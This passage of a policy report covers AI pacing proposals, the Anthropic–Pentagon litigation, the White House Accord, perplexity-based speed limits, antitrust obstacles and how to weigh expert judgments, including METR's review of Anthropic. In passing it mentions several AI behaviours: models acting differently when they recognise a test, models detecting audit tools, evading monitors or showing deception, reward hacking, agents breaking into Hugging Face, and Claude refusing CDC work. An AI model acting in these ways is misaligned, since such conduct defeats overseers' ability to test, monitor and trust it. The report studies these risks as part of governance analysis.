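| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, 2026, for the government, by two judges to one |
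| Result | A permanent injunction in Anthropic's favour | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic across the federal government and its contractors.

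The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute about an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

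Lin's account makes some of these worries look weaker. In one case, Claude refused work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had stopped claiming that it could, but the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

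All developers do that. The ruling could therefore apply to any supplier whose safeguards conflict with what the Pentagon wants. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this objection in her dissent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

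Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force for now, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it.

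### What a developer can refuse

Anthropic kept both limits, but few developers could have done so as easily. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, well under 1% of its revenue. The ban on doing business with military contractors was a much greater threat, and Anthropic needed an independent court to lift it. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that depended on defence contracts, or worked in a country where judges rarely rule against the government, would have had much less power to refuse.

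Anthropic's refusal also did not necessarily stop the military from using AI in the ways the company feared. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without frontier models or try to compel a company to supply them.

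Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its contractual limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Training a limit into the model gives better protection, but the appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms this way as part of the risk. The court's reasoning gives suppliers that want to avoid a designation a reason to rely on contracts, even though they are the weaker safeguard.

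The dispute was about how the military may use a finished model, so it is weaker evidence that Washington would force a developer to release a model it wanted to delay. The government's treatment of Fable 5 suggests otherwise.

### Crash programmes and deterrence

Some people want governments to lead the race to develop AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The government would sign contracts lasting several years with developers, cloud companies and data centre builders, and give their orders priority over those of other customers. The companies could stay private and keep their profits.

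*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares a national "AGI Manhattan Project" in the United States with a laboratory shared by several countries. The national project could impose strict security and stop domestic developers from racing each other. Other countries would also see it as a US attempt to win outright, which would give them a reason to start their own programmes.

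Some researchers take the rivalry as given and propose using deterrence to make racing pointless. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors suggested that the major powers should be ready to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. A rival might begin by hacking a training run to spoil the model, and attack the data centre if that failed. A government that expected to lose its investment this way would have little reason to try.

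The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, but an approaching missile is much easier to recognise than a dangerous advance in AI. A government that underestimated a rival's progress would act too late, and one that overestimated it could start a war over a harmless project. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, 苏 and 贾 (2025) warn more generally that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides differences in how the technologies work and cause harm. They add that the Cold War comparison reduces the problem to two powers and ignores everyone else. Private companies make many of the decisions about AI, and a company may not slow down just because its government is afraid.

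### What each side would have to check

An agreement to hold back would last only if each country could find out in time that the other had broken it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay before a rival's progress becomes visible can destroy restraint that both sides want. For countries, some things are much easier to check than others:

- **Chips and data centres.** Few factories make advanced chips, and a large data centre needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips, though smaller sites might escape them.
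- **What the chips are doing.** A building full of chips may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and it looks much the same from outside. Inspectors would need access to the site or records from the chips that the owner could not falsify.
- **What unreleased models can do.** A country could keep its best model secret. Even if it allowed tests, the model might behave differently because it recognised them.
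- **Better methods.** Researchers can find ways to get more from the same chips, and such discoveries leave almost no physical trace.
- **Human control of weapons.** The understanding that Bessent described would be especially hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not.

Neither country has yet offered the other this kind of access. American reviews before release are voluntary. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. CNA reports that, unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. Foreign experts can directly test the many models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download, but they cannot see what a company has kept back.

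Chinese and American experts have at least been discussing these problems. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to CISS (2026). Participants can work out what inspectors should look for, but any inspection would need their governments' permission.

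## Agreements among competing developers to limit speed

AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for their governments. A developer that wants to slow down has good reason to seek such an agreement, because it achieves much less alone. Gan calculates the difference for the three-lab race described earlier, in which each lab puts half its compute into making models more capable and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts that share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three labs collectively, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The rivals slow down a little because each now has better odds of winning and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. If all three labs cut their shares to 0.06%, the chance would fall to 6%. If the cut is only to 10%, one lab acting alone lowers the chance to 68%, and all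 three together lower it to 52%.

A promise by all three labs would not be enough, because each could still gain by secretly going faster than the agreed pace. An agreement needs a limit that everyone can measure, a way to check that each lab keeps to it, and a penalty for breaking it. It also needs permission under competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

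In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months, but it had no way to enforce the request. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, and no lab paused. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing, and it does not mean halting training.

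Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

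Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models show deception and other faults that researchers can study. He believes even one or two extra years of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside each company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges and about the same access as the company's own risk staff. They could publish their conclusions, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad.
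2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, from a law firm, gives the example of a model that can break into software at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to show that the model met set alignment standards before developing it further. Companies could also limit training compute, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI.
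3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast it is developing AI but does not slow it down. The most ambitious part of the plan, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, is also where measurement is weakest. Amodei compares the limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself.

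### Support from rivals and employees

The heads of Anthropic's main American rivals backed the essay within days, but their support varied. Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

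Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not address either of Amodei's reasons. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

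The essay followed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the letter drew more than 1,300 signatures from employees of every US frontier AI company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes the signatories as computer scientists. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign it.

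Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, take a similar position. They think the letter assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down would help. They are unsure whether all these assumptions are right, so they recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

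### Who would gain from a slowdown

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, which gives this prediction some support.

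Karpf objects more specifically to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines, but an AI company could withdraw its invitation. Evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff around them would also be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

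Other critics worry about competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

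Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on what it limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed. Such a limit restrains only the companies that have reached it, so followers could catch up and Anthropic would lose some of its lead. Compulsory audits could have the opposite effect, because a small company may have to pay nearly as much for them as a large one. Critics are right to distrust a private meeting where the largest companies choose between such rules.

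Amodei (2026) answered some of these objections on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obey the new rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

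A law would answer Karpf's point about bank supervisors, since companies could no longer send the evaluators away, but it would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators or how much. Even the voluntary version has fallen short so far. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but complains that neither company gives evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

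### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown but wanted the companies to do something about safety. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

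- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

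The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord says its measures may one day become law, but for now it imposes no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

If these controls applied in the release example at the start of this report, the outside evaluator might confirm that the model had recognised the test, and the directors would hear about it from someone other than the chief executive. But the Accord sets no limit on speed, so the company could still launch before its rival.

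Gan's model suggests that this omission matters a great deal. Audits might push companies to do more safety research, so Gan raises the share of compute that every lab spends on it and recalculates the race.

| Compute spent on safety research | Compute that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
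| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points because the labs respond by racing faster. The extra research makes another month of delay less valuable, while the reward for getting ahead stays the same. The labs also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% at their old pace, but only to 66% once they speed up.

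The model probably exaggerates this response. Its labs put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers, but they lose nothing by this because the model omits revenue earned during the race. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they could not speed up as much, and the extra safety research would lower the risk further. However, the Accord does not require any company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, and Gan does not try to measure how well the Accord's monitoring would catch a dangerous model.

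### A limit based on predicting text

The promise to set shared standards did not specify what the companies would measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an answer in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

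Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.7 means about 50%.

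Developers obtain this score from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to appear as the score falls, though nobody knows beforehand which ones. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.7 and 0.68.

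Under his proposal, developers would promise not to train a model past an agreed perplexity score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Once they reached the milestone, the developers would set the next limit. Unlike a cap on compute, a perplexity limit would still bind a developer that found a way to train better models on the same chips. It would also apply equally whether the progress came from human researchers or AI.

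Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledges. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows how low it can go. Most importantly, the score misses improvements that developers make after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on December 4, arguing mainly that limiting perplexity alone could not contain the risk. He also published the scores of successive Claude models. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable while its pretraining score stays the same. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI developed.

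| Model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the score once it became a target. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize that reward instead of doing what people want.

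Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same gap in OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based only on this pretraining score would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

These are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies may disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also use embedded auditors and make companies wait before they use a new model internally to build its successor. Several measures together are harder to cheat, but companies have more to argue about when one measure shows danger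 and another does not.

Kaplan's figures also show a problem with the limits on training compute that Amodei had suggested. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer, so a cap at that level would not have restrained them.

### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they condemn some agreements without hearing any justification, including price fixing and plain agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead explains that a court could see a joint pause as one of these, since competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

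A court might not accept the danger as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and judges cannot decide that it is too dangerous for one industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, where a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who bought nothing from the companies.

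The legal risk depends on how closely the companies bind themselves. It is greatest if they all sign a contract to pause together, whereas there is no agreement to prosecute if each decides independently to pause after a failed test. Under an intermediate version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each company would contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties make companies more likely to keep to a pause, but they would also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement.

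Companies already share some safety information without much legal risk. US authorities said in 2014 that exchanging technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this reasoning could cover flaws in AI models and reports of incidents, but not necessarily the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety and had been working together on it for several weeks. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

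Officials of both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety is already legal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

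No antitrust exemption appears to have been granted. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was still asking contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether AI companies needed one. The Justice Department has considered new guidance and offered to meet any lab with concerns. The Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and regulators had not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

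Guidance would show when federal officials intended to sue, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. In September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Given the risk of such suits, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to avoid even a well-designed agreement.

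Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. If Congress enacted the speed limits in Amodei's November proposal, companies could follow them without an exemption. A law could also set penalties and bind developers that never signed the Accord.

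## Who can judge whether an AI system is safe

Even if a law limited the speed of AI development, someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough for its developer to go further. Legislators, judges and most company directors cannot test a frontier model, so they rely on people who can. Those people disagree, and the ones who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it.

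In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and opinions in a field thoroughly but may be wrong about its main questions. Many people are experts in the strong sense on how to build AI models, since their models work. But nobody has yet been able to demonstrate more than the weaker kind of expertise on whether a future model will cause a catastrophe.

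Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the specialists' arguments, their qualifications, their interests, their track records, and how many others in the field agree with them.

### Arguments and qualifications

A layperson usually can't check the technical claims in an argument between specialists but can see whether each one answers the other's objections. If one always does and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that this evidence is weak, because a trained debater can look equally good.

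People without technical training can see some of the faults in a safety argument. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of automated AI research in its February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

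Long debate does not always lead specialists to agree, though. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events) debate threats to humanity for months. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

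Comparing experts' qualifications does not resolve such disagreements either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun thinks these fears are badly overblown. They won it for making neural networks work, which is a different skill from predicting what very capable ones will do.

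### Interests

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by nonprofits. The researchers need not have lied, since money can also affect which questions people ask and how they interpret unclear results.

Employees of AI developers often own shares in them, so the same suspicion applies. But it is hard to avoid relying on experts with a stake in the outcome, because outsiders can examine unreleased models only if the developer lets them. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine until the company hands over its trial data, but no US agency has a comparable general power over AI models.

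People who warn about AI have interests too. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money may exaggerate its findings to outsiders, and many AI safety groups depend on donors who already share their fears. Employees who own valuable shares in an AI company deserve more attention when they call its model dangerous than when they call it safe, though a warning can also promote the model by making it seem powerful.

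### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the predicted day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the layperson doesn't understand the method.

Aviation and medicine produce many records like this. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, often in aircraft designs that have been in service for decades, and independent investigators study the crashes. Medical researchers can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. Unlike some AI models, an aircraft wing also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

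AI developers have a track record on everyday faults, such as how often a model invents facts or fails at a coding task, but not on the events that people fear most. The four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT came out are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, the chance of four years without one would still have been about two in three. Even at 50% a year, it would have been one in sixteen. The models of 2022 were also much less capable than today's, so we can infer little about current models from their record.

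Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts also gave a higher estimate of extinction risk, but when the institute compared individual forecasters, it found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term danger.

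### When agreement counts as evidence

If no single expert is clearly reliable, a layperson might go with the majority. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this works. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and an evaluator passes 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 80%. If a second, equally accurate evaluator tests it independently and also passes it, the chance rises to 94%.

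But if the second evaluator just repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 80%, no matter how many more evaluators do the same. An extra opinion adds evidence for a claim only if the person giving it was more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Goldman's example of opinions that add no evidence is those of a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes.

AI evaluators can be financially independent of one another and still make the same mistakes. If they all use the same auditing tool, and the model can detect that tool, they will all pass the model. Researchers who read the same papers and move between the same few companies may also share mistakes. A second evaluator is therefore much more useful if it uses different methods.

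Surveys show that AI researchers are far from agreeing about the risks. The largest, from 2023, asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent loss of control at 5%, but more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and AI has changed a great deal since.

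The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that answers new questions every month. The panel began with 339 members, including computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy specialists, and the institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. In the results it published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful but limited assistant. Since experts are this unsure how capable AI will be in 2030, they can't be sure how dangerous it will be. They gave these answers before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic.

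### Scientific panels

Governments have tried to get something more useful than an average of expert opinions by having scientists review the evidence together. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on it, but the writers had the final say, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The AI report sets out what the published research supports and where experts disagree, and makes no policy recommendations.

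The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members over American objections in February 2026. The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and come from more of the world than the AI companies do. Their annual report, like the safety report, is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

These panels can establish that a danger is real and make it harder for a government or company to dismiss it. They can't say whether a particular model is safe to release next week, because they work on a yearly schedule, depend largely on published research, and can't force a developer to hand over a model. They also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two scientists who both put the chance of disaster at 1% may disagree about whether to go ahead, and their knowledge of AI gives neither a better claim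 to decide for everyone else.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to a company's records can fill some of these gaps. The most detailed example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined whether AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI. The pace of that development affects how much time there is to make the next model safe.

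Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, and surveys of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models themselves. Donations fund METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

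Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which combines many test scores and rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

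In looking for the cause, the team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right about their own work, faster coding does not shorten a training run, and an experiment that takes only an hour to set up can still fail.

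Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where evidence had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. The missing evidence includes the details of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't verify METR's statement that it found nothing likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. That division is one of the main quantities in Gan's race model.

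Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a second evaluator or a government. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

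METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI had accelerated the company's research. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as significant but not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

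Part of the difficulty is that "twice as fast" can mean two things. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's current progress with that of an earlier period. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that Anthropic's August claim compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. People who agree on all the data could therefore reach different conclusions about whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two.

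METR does fairly well on Goldman's tests. It has criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in six months, so its agreement with the company on other points carries some weight. According to Mowshowitz, its own staff had not expected a large acceleration, which counts against their forecasting but makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. But METR's independence has limits. It used Anthropic's data and Anthropic's index, so it would share any error in them. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

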